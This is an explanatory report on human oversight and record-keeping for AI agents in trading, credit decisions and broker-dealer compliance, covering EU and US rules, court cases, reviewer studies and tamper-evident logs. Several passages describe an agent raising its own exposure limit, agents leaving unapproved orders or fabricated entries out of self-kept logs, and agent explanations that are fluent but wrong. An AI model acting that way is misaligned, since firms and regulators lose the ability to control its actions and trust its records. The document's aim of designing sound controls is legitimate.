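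This code is more useful when combined with records of software changes. An auditor investigating a strange order can look up the algorithm that made the decision, then find out when it last changed and who approved the change, even though that person never saw the order.

The field works less well if an AI agent chooses a trade and a trader approves it. It holds only one code, so the firm has to decide whether the person or the algorithm was responsible. If the firm enters the trader's code, the record will not show that the agent chose the share, the price and the quantity. A firm that wants to know later whether its traders were approving trades without reviewing them should store the agent's proposal and the trader's decision separately. It should also keep the model version and the documents the agent read, for which the format has no dedicated fields.

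New clock rules have applied since 2 March 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ*. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) require high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of Coordinated Universal Time, the world's reference time, and to record times to a tenth of a microsecond or better. One second is enough for voice trading. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2025) also requires firms to document the exact point in the system where they apply the timestamp.

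The clocks on the approval screen and the order system need to agree, although a human approval does not need to be timed to the microsecond. If the approval clock runs two seconds slow, an order sent one second before the trader approved it will appear in the log one second after the approval, which hides the breach. If the approval clock runs two seconds fast, an order sent one second after the approval will appear one second before it, and the firm will have to explain why this was not a breach.

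Trade reporting rules may change. In June 2025 ESMA decided against amending the standards for transaction reports and exchange order data because it wanted to review the overlapping reporting systems together, according to its *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting and RTS 24* (2025). In July 2026 it recommended that firms report each transaction once, in a common format that different authorities can reuse, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA final report on the call for evidence* (2026). Linklaters' *ESMA's final report proposes annual net cost savings* adds that ESMA would discourage national regulators from taking action over errors in certain fields. These proposals concern what firms send to regulators, and a firm would still have its own reasons to record who or what made each decision.

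### What regulators have said about AI in trading

Regulation 2017/589 and MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading, do not specifically address AI, but ESMA expects firms to apply both to AI. A trading system that meets the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system must also comply with that Act, but the Act does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk. The list of high-risk uses comes up for review every year.

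According to ESMA, a trader's sign-off does not take a firm outside the algorithmic trading rules if a computer has determined any of the order's details, such as its price, quantity or timing. An AI tool that only alerts a trader to an opportunity is outside the rules, provided the trade itself is not algorithmic. If the tool also fills in the price and the trader clicks "approve", the firm needs the full set of tests, limits and monitoring.

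This seems right. Requiring a click may catch some errors, though it did not in the Citigroup trader's case. If adding a click exempted a firm from the other controls, the firm would have a strong incentive to add one and little reason to make it a meaningful check.

ESMA also describes a common arrangement in which AI produces a trading signal and conventional software turns it into orders, often without human intervention. The conventional software could work correctly and still trade on a bad signal. ESMA includes generative AI among the AI techniques and wants firms to consider the full range of possible signals when they set limits.

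Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work, and ESMA infers from this that the algorithms should be explainable. ESMA does not say how a firm could show that a large language model is explainable. An agent's own explanation of a trade may be fluent but wrong, as with the insurer's invoices.

Approval at launch also assumes that the program stays the same. ESMA advises firms to consider retesting after they retrain a machine-learning component or replace an outside provider, and it warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A firm that rents a language model may not control when the model changes, but it remains fully responsible. ESMA also wants firms to be able to suspend outsourced trading without the supplier's consent. The simplest precaution is to approve one version of the model and let the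 approval lapse when the version changes.

### Limits for an agent that chooses its actions

Software can easily check a share order because the order has a few known fields, and the software can compare those fields with set limits on price, value and volume. An agent built on a language model may have an email account, a web browser and access to several internal systems, and it can choose kinds of action that nobody considered when setting the limits.

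An agent told to reduce a fund's exposure to a bank's shares could sell some of them, buy options that gain value if the shares fall, email a broker to find a private buyer, or raise the fund's exposure limit so that the position no longer breaches it. A maximum order value would catch an oversized sale. It might miss an oversized options purchase, because the price of options can be small compared with the exposure they create, and it would not apply to the email or the changed limit.

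The fund could recover much of the old protection by letting the agent act only through an ordinary order form. The existing checks would then work as they do for any trading program. The agent would lose some of the flexibility that made it attractive, but this is probably worthwhile for trades and payments. The restriction helps less with letters that advise a client or explain a refused loan, because the important part of a letter is its meaning, which numerical limits can't check.

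Testing also provides weaker assurance. A conventional trading program usually does the same thing each time it receives the same data, whereas a language-model agent may not, and it also reads free text that no tester can list in advance. Suppose a firm gives an agent 1,000 realistic tasks and finds no serious errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of a clean result is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

which is about 5% when p is 0.3%. By the usual 95% standard, then, the test cannot rule out three serious errors per thousand actions. For an agent that takes 2,000 actions a day, that would be six a day. A clean run of 100,000 tests would bring the figure down to about one error every 17 days, but only if the tests resembled the real work.

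Knight shows that ordinary software can be unpredictable. Its router contained no AI, yet its staff did not know what it would do because they had forgotten what was on one server. A limit on the firm's total position would have worked without anyone understanding the fault, and it would work the same way on an agent's trades.

Stopping an agent can be harder than stopping an order router. An agent halted midway through a task may have sold shares without buying their replacements, or cancelled a payment instruction without entering the corrected one. The firm therefore needs a record of completed steps and somebody who can finish the task or reverse it. The European rules address a similar problem by requiring that a shutdown not disrupt the market.

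The comparison is weakest on speed. Trading firms had to give up approving each order, but many agents work slowly enough for a person to keep up. The insurer's agent handles 1,000 invoices a month. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 83 hours, roughly half of one employee's time. The insurer could justify the cost if errors were expensive enough. Reviewing only the 40 largest invoices would be a decision about cost, and the insurer should be able to show that its limits and tests are good enough for the other 960.

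## Credit decisions: when a human review counts in law

The insurer in the earlier examples can choose how many invoices a person approves. A lender has less freedom over consumer loans because European law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. Those restrictions may still apply when an employee confirms an AI agent's refusal, depending on what the employee examined and whether they could have decided differently. The lender may have to prove both points years later.

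### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the applicant, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the applicant's explicit consent. If the lender relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can ask for a person to intervene, put their case and contest the result.

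In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected the German credit agency SCHUFA's argument that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to intervene, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. The judges there asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

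The CJEU held that a credit score could itself count as an automated decision under Article 22. The word "decision" is broad enough to cover the result of a credit calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. On whether the score affected OQ significantly, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". If a lender draws that strongly on a score, the score largely determines the outcome before a loan officer reviews the application.

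The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe the applicant an explanation of the score. The bank might owe one but would usually be unable to give it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) reads the judgment more broadly, so that a lender's decision remains automated if an employee merely accepts the system's recommendation. That is a sensible view of Article 22, but the CJEU only needed to classify the agency's score, and it left open whether the bank's own refusal was automated too. A bank therefore can't change the score's status by hiring more loan officers if they still refuse nearly everyone who scores badly.

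As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the CJEU's ruling rests on a finding of fact about how banks used the score. The court did not set a percentage of refusals above which a score counts as determining the outcome. If a bank refuses 990 of every 1,000 applicants below a cut-off, its practice looks like the one in the case. If it refuses 600 after looking at other evidence, the score probably does not determine the outcome. Nobody knows where the threshold lies between those figures, but a lender can count how often applicants with bad scores get loans.

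### When the lender runs its own agent

A lender that builds its own credit agent cannot attribute a refusal to an outside agency. A gap in protection is less of a concern here, because the applicant can ask the lender for all the information about the decision. Whether the refusal is "solely" automated then depends on whether the loan officer played a large enough part in it.

The EU's data protection authorities said in guidelines revised in 2018 that a firm cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A review does not count if the officer routinely applies the agent's result without influencing it. The guidelines are not binding law, though the CJEU has cited them.

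Britain has since put a similar test into statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about what qualifies.

The British Act also relaxes the restriction itself. A lender may generally automate significant decisions that use ordinary personal data, provided it informs applicants and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A British lender with a token reviewer may therefore have been free to automate the decision openly, but it probably never offered the applicant those safeguards because it had labelled the decision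 human.

The EU may also amend Article 22. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law, which included a GDPR change that would let a lender treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The EU governments' first draft appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) lists no change to Article 22 among the GDPR amendments. Talks cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy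 concerns*. As of December 2026, lenders therefore still work under the existing Article 22.

A lender can lawfully have an officer decide every refusal, or it can automate refusals under one of the exceptions and have an officer review only those where the applicant asks for a person. Suppose it refuses 3,000 applications a month and a proper review takes 20 minutes (both figures are invented). If an officer really decides every refusal, the work takes 1,000 hours a month. If the lender automates and 5% of refused applicants ask for a person, it takes 50 hours. However, automation depends on applicants knowing that they can ask, and it leaves errors uncorrected for those who don't ask.

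### What the applicant can find out

Applicants can't contest a refusal they don't understand. In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court, the information she received even suggested she was creditworthy.

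The CJEU held that a person subject to an automated decision has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must show which personal data the system used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not use either to challenge the result. For a credit profile, the court suggested that it might be enough to tell the applicant how far different data would have changed the outcome.

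A firm that regards some of this information as a trade secret has to give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides the matter by weighing the firm's interests against the applicant's.

An explanation such as "With €300 more income a month you would have qualified" is useful to an applicant, but it has to be true of the system that refused the loan. Han's credit experiment showed how a small model update can reverse an old refusal. Han adds that fixing the version of a hosted AI model does not preserve everything around it, such as the responses of the tools it called. The safest course is to calculate on the day of the refusal what would have changed the result, and to store the answer with the inputs.

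These disputes also last for years. An Austrian court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019, and the CJEU gave its judgment in February 2025. OQ complained to the Hesse commissioner in October 2018 and waited more than five years for the CJEU's ruling.

### The American duty to give reasons

US federal law has no general rule that a person must make or review a consumer credit decision, but it does require lenders to give reasons for a refusal. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The lender must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. It is not enough to say that the applicant fell below the lender's minimum score or to cite internal policy.

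The official commentary on the rule requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. A lender that uses an agent to write refusal letters should therefore take the reasons from the scoring calculation or the officer's notes and use the agent only to put them into readable English.

The commentary also covers lenders that combine a score with human judgment. If the applicant fails at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the scored factors. If the applicant passes and an officer then refuses the loan, they must come from the officer's assessment. If the score falls in a middle band and an officer then refuses the loan, the reasons should come from both. The record therefore has to show which stage produced the refusal, so a single field marked "declined" is not enough.

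For consumer credit, Regulation B requires the lender to keep the application, the information it used and the statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant of its decision. The regulation does not expressly require the lender to keep the model, but a lender that has discarded the factor scores will struggle to show that the reasons it gave were the real ones.

### The EU AI Act

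The EU AI Act classes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, apart from those that detect financial fraud. Loans to companies fall outside this category. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds its own credit agent is both. Four articles deal with oversight and logs:

| Article | General duty | Treatment of financial institutions |
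|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can record events automatically throughout its life | No special rule |
| 14 | People can understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it | No special rule |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | The logs form part of the records required by financial services law |
| 26 | The deployer assigns oversight to competent people with authority, monitors the system and keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Following financial rules on internal governance satisfies the monitoring duty, and the logs join the firm's other regulatory records |

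The financial supervisor will normally enforce these duties against a bank, so the bank should not need a separate archive for a separate regulator.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures that suit its risk and autonomy. It does not require a person to approve each credit decision. Supervisors may want more than the article requires. An official at the European Banking Authority said in May 2026 that people should check AI credit assessments at several points in the process, according to The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*.

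Article 12 specifically requires the logs of remote biometric identification systems to identify the people who verified a match, but it has no equivalent provision for credit scoring. A lender could therefore log every run of the model and still be unable to tell whether an officer read the application. To show that a review was real, the lender will have to record more than Article 12 spells out.

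Six months is also short compared with the five-year disputes involving SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet. But the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. A lender could reasonably keep the complete file until the time for a legal challenge has passed and delete unrelated data, such as documents the agent retrieved but did not use.

None of these four duties applies to credit scoring yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Even after that date, a system already on the market is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption may not last long for an agent whose model changes every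 few months.

The AI Act also contains a right to an explanation that applies whether or not a decision is solely automated, so adding a loan officer would not remove it. The right covers significant decisions that a deployer makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, if the person affected considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

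### Do reviewers correct AI advice?

The law assumes that a person with enough authority and information will improve decisions, or at least catch some bad ones. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested this assumption with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

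The researchers first had 528 members of the public play a game that stood in for borrowing. Each received 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30. This grew to 300 units, and the player chose how much to send back to the lender. The bankers later saw 12 pairs of these borrowers and picked one from each pair. They knew the borrowers' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and their pay depended on what one of their chosen borrowers had sent back. The human resources staff made similar choices about whom to hire for an arithmetic task.

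One group of professionals worked without AI. Another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The last group had a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

| Bankers' group | Average repayment from the borrowers they chose | Average if they had followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
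| No AI | 109.1 | Not applicable |
| Generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |

The advice did not improve the bankers' results, although following it would have earned them about 10 more units with the generic AI and 8 with the fair one. Across both professions, people followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random. They followed the generic AI, which was biased, as readily as the fair one. In the combined sample, professionals without AI favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men.

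Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The two problems can evidently coexist, since the professionals ignored most of the useful advice but still adopted some of the prejudice. Their reluctance had one benefit, because a system acting alone would have applied the generic AI's preferences every time.

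The experiment probably exaggerates how much the bankers lost by ignoring the AI. The researchers trained the models on the same 528 people the bankers later judged and kept no separate test group, so the models may do less well with new borrowers. The bankers also had little to add, since they did no better than random choice without AI and could not look at a payslip or telephone the applicant. The result therefore applies more to people reviewing a short summary than to a loan officer with a full file.

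Automation bias can be severe when the reviewer's task is harder. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from about 82% to 46%.

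Review worked better at a US child-abuse hotline that De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). A technical fault made the hotline's software show wrong risk scores for some calls. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had heard about the allegation and could look up the family's records, which gave them grounds to doubt a wrong score.

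That difference in evidence seems to matter more than the profession. The hotline staff knew things that a faulty score did not reflect, whereas the bankers saw the same few characteristics that the AI used. Züger and colleagues, who studied consumer lending through roundtables and expert interviews, propose giving human reviewers the distinct role of handling special cases. This is a good use of an officer's time, since a document or a phone call is most likely to change the decision when an application is unusual.

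The 13 professionals in the Joint Research Centre's follow-up interviews generally put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. A lender can provide feedback on loans it grants, but it rarely learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

### One refusal, two files

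Suppose an applicant asks a European lender for €18,000 over five years at 7% interest. The payslips in the application show that the applicant has worked for the same company for six years and signed a new contract four months ago. The lender's AI agent counts only those four months as time in the job and, mainly for that reason, calculates a score of 0.46, below the threshold of 0.50. It recommends refusal and sends the case to a loan officer.

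In one version, the officer opens the agent's summary and confirms the refusal 12 seconds later. In the other, the officer opens the payslips, corrects the start date and has the agent recalculate the score, which rises to 0.52, a pass. The lender checks affordability only for applicants who pass, so the officer does that next. The applicant takes home €2,400 a month and already pays €780 towards other debts. The new loan would add about €356, bringing repayments to 47% of income. The lender's limit is 40%, so the officer refuses the loan.

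| Record | File without real review | File with real review |
|---|---|---|
| Material opened | The agent's summary | Application, payslips and list of debts |
| Time spent | 12 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Change to the agent's work | None | Corrected start date, with both scores stored |
| Officer's power to approve | Not recorded | May approve up to €25,000 against the agent's advice |
| Reason for refusal | "Below threshold" | Repayments would exceed 40% of income |
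| What would change the result | Not recorded | A loan of €9,000 on the same terms would fit the limit |

Both files end in a refusal, so an auditor who counted only how often officers disagreed with the agent would see no difference between them. But the applicant who received the agent's explanation would learn that they had not been in their job long enough, and might wait a year before reapplying, while the other would know they could ask for €9,000 that afternoon.

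The first file would be weak evidence of human involvement under Article 22, because the officer did not consider the relevant data and nothing shows that they had the authority to approve the loan. An American lender with the same file might do better under Regulation B. If its letter gave "length of employment" as the reason, that reason would be accurate because the model did score that factor, even though the decision relied on a wrong date.

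The second file is stronger because the officer changed something and left a record that another person can check against the payslips. The 17 minutes are much weaker evidence, since an officer can leave a document open without reading it. Keeping the file in a tamper-evident log would not make the review more thorough.

The lender could test whether its officers really review cases by planting known errors in some of them, with safeguards so that no real applicant suffers. Officers who agree with the agent 98% of the time may be accepting its decisions without checking them, or the agent may simply be excellent. If they also catch 45 of 50 planted errors, the lender has good evidence that they are reading the files. If they catch only five, it would be safer for the lender to treat its refusals as automated and give applicants the rights that follow.

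## Broker-dealer records: what the audit log must show

A lender with poor records may be unable to defend refusing a loan, but a US broker-dealer, which trades securities for clients or for itself, can break the law merely by losing records, even if every trade in them was correct. The main rule, the SEC's Rule 17a-4, covers orders, letters and manuals in detail but does not mention AI, so firms must work out which of an agent's records fall under it. They must also decide what else to log, because a firm can comply with the rule and still be unable to show that anyone approved a particular trade.

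### What Rule 17a-4 requires

A companion rule, 17a-3, lists records that a broker must create. Rule 17a-4 sets how long the broker must keep these and other records, and in what form. The periods vary, as eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, the government's online edition of the rule, shows:

| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Daily record of purchases and sales | 6 years |
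| Memorandum of each customer order | 3 years |
| Business communications, and any approvals of them | 3 years |
| Evidence that a client gave someone discretion over an account | 3 years |
| Compliance and supervision manuals, with every revision | 3 years after the firm stops using them |
| Terms on which a client opened an account | 6 years after the account closes |

Most of these requirements apply to an agent as written. An email that an agent sends a client about a trade is a business communication, so the firm must keep it and any approval of it. If the firm raises the value above which an agent's orders need approval, it must also keep the old version of its manual, so an examiner can see which limit applied on the day of a trade.

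The approvals that the rule explicitly mentions are for communications. For trades, FINRA's supervision rule requires written evidence that a principal (a qualified supervisor) reviewed them, but the review can happen after the trade.

Until 2023, broker-dealers that stored these records electronically had to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a staff guide for small firms, explains that they may now also use a system that allows changes, if it keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every modification and deletion, including who made it, where applicable. The firm must be able to re-create the original record.

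If an employee changes the quantity on a stored order from 1,200 shares to 120, unalterable storage keeps the original record and adds the correction as a new one. Under the alternative, the screen may show 120, but the system must also keep the time of the change, the employee's name and enough data to restore the 1,200.

The rule requires a firm to record the identity of the "individual" who made a change, "if applicable". An agent is not an individual, so a firm could argue that it need not log a name when an agent alters a record. The firm would be wiser to identify both the agent and the employee responsible for it.

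WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) notes that the audit trail requirement applies to the daily record of trades but not to each update of that record during the day. By the same reasoning, if an agent drafts five versions of an order and submits the last, the four discarded versions may never enter a required record, so a firm that wants them would have to keep them voluntarily.

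Many firms will store agent logs with a cloud company or an AI supplier. An outside company that keeps a broker's required records must promise the SEC in writing that regulators can access them. Cloud companies can make a more limited promise, but only if the broker can access the records without the company's help. According to the SEC's guide, a broker that needs the supplier to decrypt its records does not qualify.

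### What FINRA and the SEC have said about AI

FINRA's oversight report for 2026, published in December 2025, creates no new requirements (FINRA, 2025). Its chapter on generative AI, *GenAI*, offers practices for firms to consider, such as storing logs of prompts (users' instructions to a model) and outputs, tracking which model version they used and when, and having people check outputs regularly.

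The chapter also contains FINRA's warning about agents that act without approval, but it does not specify any action that needs approval. It leaves firms to consider where to put a human in the loop and how to track what an agent does. An examiner could not penalise a broker just for ignoring these suggestions, but a broker that FINRA accuses of poor supervision will find it much harder to defend itself without a log.

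Later statements have changed little. None of the 23 current priorities in FINRA's June 2026 policy agenda was a rule specifically about AI. FINRA's technology chief, Steve Randich, said in October that firms' obligations "don't change because of AI" and that firms need employees who are accountable for AI processes, according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* reports that SEC examiners plan to assess whether firms' use of AI fits their existing supervisory duties.

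At present a principal must approve most communications with retail investors before the firm uses them. In July 2026 FINRA asked for comments on a proposal to replace this requirement with risk-based supervision, according to freewritings.law's *FINRA Proposes Amendments to Rule 2210* (2026). FindKnowDo's *FINRA Seeks Comment on Making Communication Rules Principles-Based* explains that this is partly because prior approval is hard to apply to large volumes of AI-generated content. Each firm would decide which communications still need prior approval and would have to keep evidence that it followed its own procedures, according to Quest CE's *FINRA Could Reshape How Firms Review Retail Communications*.

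For an agent that writes 5,000 client messages a day, the log would then need to show which messages the firm's procedure selected for review and why the others went out without it, rather than an approval for each message. An unreviewed message about a complex product would be evidence of a fault in the selection procedure, which may have affected hundreds of similar messages.

### Clear cases and disputed ones

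Rule 17a-4 covers communications that relate to a broker's "business as such", and the SEC has never cleanly defined either "communications" or that phrase. The result for an agent's records looks roughly like this:

| Record | Position under Rule 17a-4 |
|---|---|
| An order the agent placed | Clearly covered |
| A message the agent sent to a client | Clearly covered |
| The procedures that say when the agent needs approval | Clearly covered |
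| An employee's prompt and the AI's reply, used only inside the firm | Disputed |
| A proposal that the reviewer rejected | Unclear unless it took the form of a business communication |
| The agent's calls to tools and its written reasoning | No specific guidance |

In *AI Prompts and Responses*, Diamond and Sheridan describe the dispute over whether firms should keep prompts as communications. One side compares a prompt to a database search or a spreadsheet formula, which firms do not normally keep as communications, while the other compares it to an internal memo, because it can show an examiner how an employee reached a decision. FINRA already treats a chatbot's messages to investors as the firm's own communications, but that does not settle how to treat a prompt that never leaves the firm.

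Diamond and Sheridan also give the argument that a prompt is an indirect communication with the AI company's staff, who may read it. This argument seems too broad, since it would also make a formula typed into an online spreadsheet a communication.

Firms now have a weaker argument that a record falls outside the phrase "business as such". In February 2026, a federal court in Illinois rejected the brokerage Arete's arguments that the phrase was unconstitutionally vague and that it did not cover some of the firm's text messages, including ones about compliance. The SEC planned to propose clarifying or removing the phrase in October 2026, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026), but it does not appear to have published a proposal by early December. The change it raised with the White House on 30 November concerns investment advisers (Corso, *SEC Eyes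 Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers*, 2026).

The dispute over how to classify prompts matters less for agents than for chatbots. If a trader types "sell 1,200 shares of the fund from this account", the prompt contains the terms of an order, and the firm needs those terms in its order memorandum however it classifies the prompt. A request to summarise a research note is much more like a search than an order. The difficult records are the messages an agent exchanges with its tools or with another agent, which no person sends or receives.

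Diamond and Sheridan think the present SEC is unlikely to seek large penalties from firms that do not keep AI prompts. But if prompts fall under the rule, a firm must keep a prompt written today until December 2029, almost a year into the next presidential term. Saurack (2026), in *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance*, finds that firms are moving towards treating AI interactions as records, and suggests doing so by default when the interactions involve customer information.

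### One order, field by field

A firm that logs only what the rule clearly covers would have the order, the client's messages and the manual, but might not have the agent's proposal or the screen the reviewer saw. The invented example below shows what a fuller entry would contain.

A client emails her broker at 09:12 on 10 November 2026 to say she needs $60,000 for a tuition bill and does not want to sell her bonds. The broker's AI agent reads the email, checks her holdings and proposes selling part of a share fund. The firm requires approval for any agent order above $50,000.

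| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity and version | Trading agent 07, release 3.2, with the exact model version | Which system acted? |
| Instruction | The client's email, and version 18 of the agent's standing instructions | What was its task? |
| Inputs | Holdings at 09:20, fund price of $51.35 at 09:21 | What information did it have? |
| Proposed action | Sell 1,200 shares of the fund from her account, at $51.20 or better, today only | What exactly did it want to do? |
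| Rule version and result | Order rules, version 41: above $50,000, send to a reviewer | Why did a person have to decide? |
| What the reviewer saw | A copy of the screen: the order, its minimum value of $61,440 and the client's email | Could the reviewer have spotted a mistake? |
| Decision | Approved without changes by a named principal | Who decided, and with what authority? |
| Times | Proposed 09:22:10, opened 09:25:41, approved 09:29:05, sent 09:29:06 | Did the approval come before the order? |
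| Execution result | The exchange's confirmation: 1,200 shares sold at $51.28, for $61,536 | Did the approved action take place? |

Suppose the fund rises sharply over the winter and the client complains that the firm should have sold her bonds. The firm can answer her immediately from the instruction field. If she complains instead that the firm sold too many shares, it can show that the number stayed at 1,200 from the proposal through the approval to the exchange's confirmation. Whether 1,200 was the right number depends on the inputs, such as the price the agent used.

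The version field matters most when an error repeats. If agent 07 starts selling the wrong fund in December, the firm can use it to find every order from the same release. Rule 17a-4 already covers software changes in one narrow case. A broker that reviews accounts for unusual activity may regenerate old reports on request instead of storing them. If it has changed its system and can no longer reproduce a report, it must produce the parameters it used at the time. The same approach would be sensible for agents, although the supplier often holds a language model's parameters.

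An identity is useful only if a single agent uses it. Saurack describes 134 "digital employees" at the bank BNY, each with its own login and a human manager. When several agents share a login, or an agent uses an employee's, the log can show which account placed an order but not who or what was using the account. Recording the agent and the approver in separate fields also avoids the problem with the single decision-maker field in European trading records.

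The log entry needs exact values throughout. "Sell some of the fund" could describe an order for 120 shares or 12,000, so an approval attached to it would prove very little. The screen copy should be the version the reviewer saw, not one the system rebuilt later from current data.

Firms can test their audit logs before an examiner does. FINRA's report mentions brokers that simulate an examination by asking their record-keeping supplier for documents. A firm using an AI agent could pick a trade the agent made eight months ago and ask for the complete log entry. If the screen copy is missing or the model version is recorded only as "latest", the firm can fix its logging for future trades before a real examination.

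### What a hash chain can detect

The example assumes that nobody altered the entry afterwards. One way to check this is with a hash chain, the series of linked codes that makes a log tamper-evident. Real systems compute each code with a hash function, which turns text of any length into a code of fixed length. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different code.

Simple arithmetic can stand in for the hash function. Each entry's code is the last three digits of the previous entry's code times 7 plus the number of shares. The chain starts from 111 and the first entry is for 400 shares, so 111 × 7 + 400 = 1,177 and the first code is 177.

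| Entry | Shares sold | Stored code | Code after someone changes entry 2 to 250 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 177 | 177 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 739 | 489 |
| 3 | 150 | 323 | 573 |

An auditor who recalculates the codes gets 489 for entry 2 and sees that it does not match the stored 739. Deleting entry 2 would also show, because entry 3 would then follow directly from 177 and have the code 389. (Three digits are far too few in practice. Changing 2,500 to 3,500 would leave the code at 739, whereas a real hash function makes such a match practically impossible to find.)

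Someone who controls the whole log can still edit entry 2 and recalculate every later code. The altered chain would end in 573 and look consistent. To catch this, the firm can send the latest code to an outside party at the end of each day. If the outside party holds 323 and the log now ends in 573, someone has rewritten it. The outside copy would also reveal that someone had deleted the last entry, which doesn't change the codes before it.

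Suppose the agent sells 5,000 shares between entries 2 and 3, and the sale is not logged. The stored codes are still 177, 739 and 323, and all three are valid. The outside copy also matches. The chain protects only logged entries, so these checks do not reveal the missing sale.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's operating software keeps about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, because an entry that is false when written gets a valid code like any other. A log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

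Rule 17a-4 leaves much the same gap. It requires storage systems to verify automatically the completeness of the process for storing records, but a system can meet that requirement by keeping everything it receives. The sale of 5,000 shares would still be missing because the system never received a record of it.

### Why another system should record the approval

A firm that says "a person approves every order" usually relies on a log written by the agent or the team that runs it. Zhao's October 2026 paper argues that such a log can never be enough to support the statement, however well the firm protects the log.

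Two versions of the same month show why an agent's own log cannot prove that a person approved every order. In one, the agent places three orders and a person approves each. In the other, it also places a fourth order without approval and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both versions, so an auditor who reads only that log cannot tell whether the fourth order was placed.

The same reasoning applies to the approval. If the agent's own software writes "approved by the principal", the entry looks the same whether or not the principal approved the action. The approval therefore has to come from a system that the agent's team cannot alter and cover the details that determine the action's effect. For the tuition order, those are the account, the fund, the 1,200 shares and the price limit.

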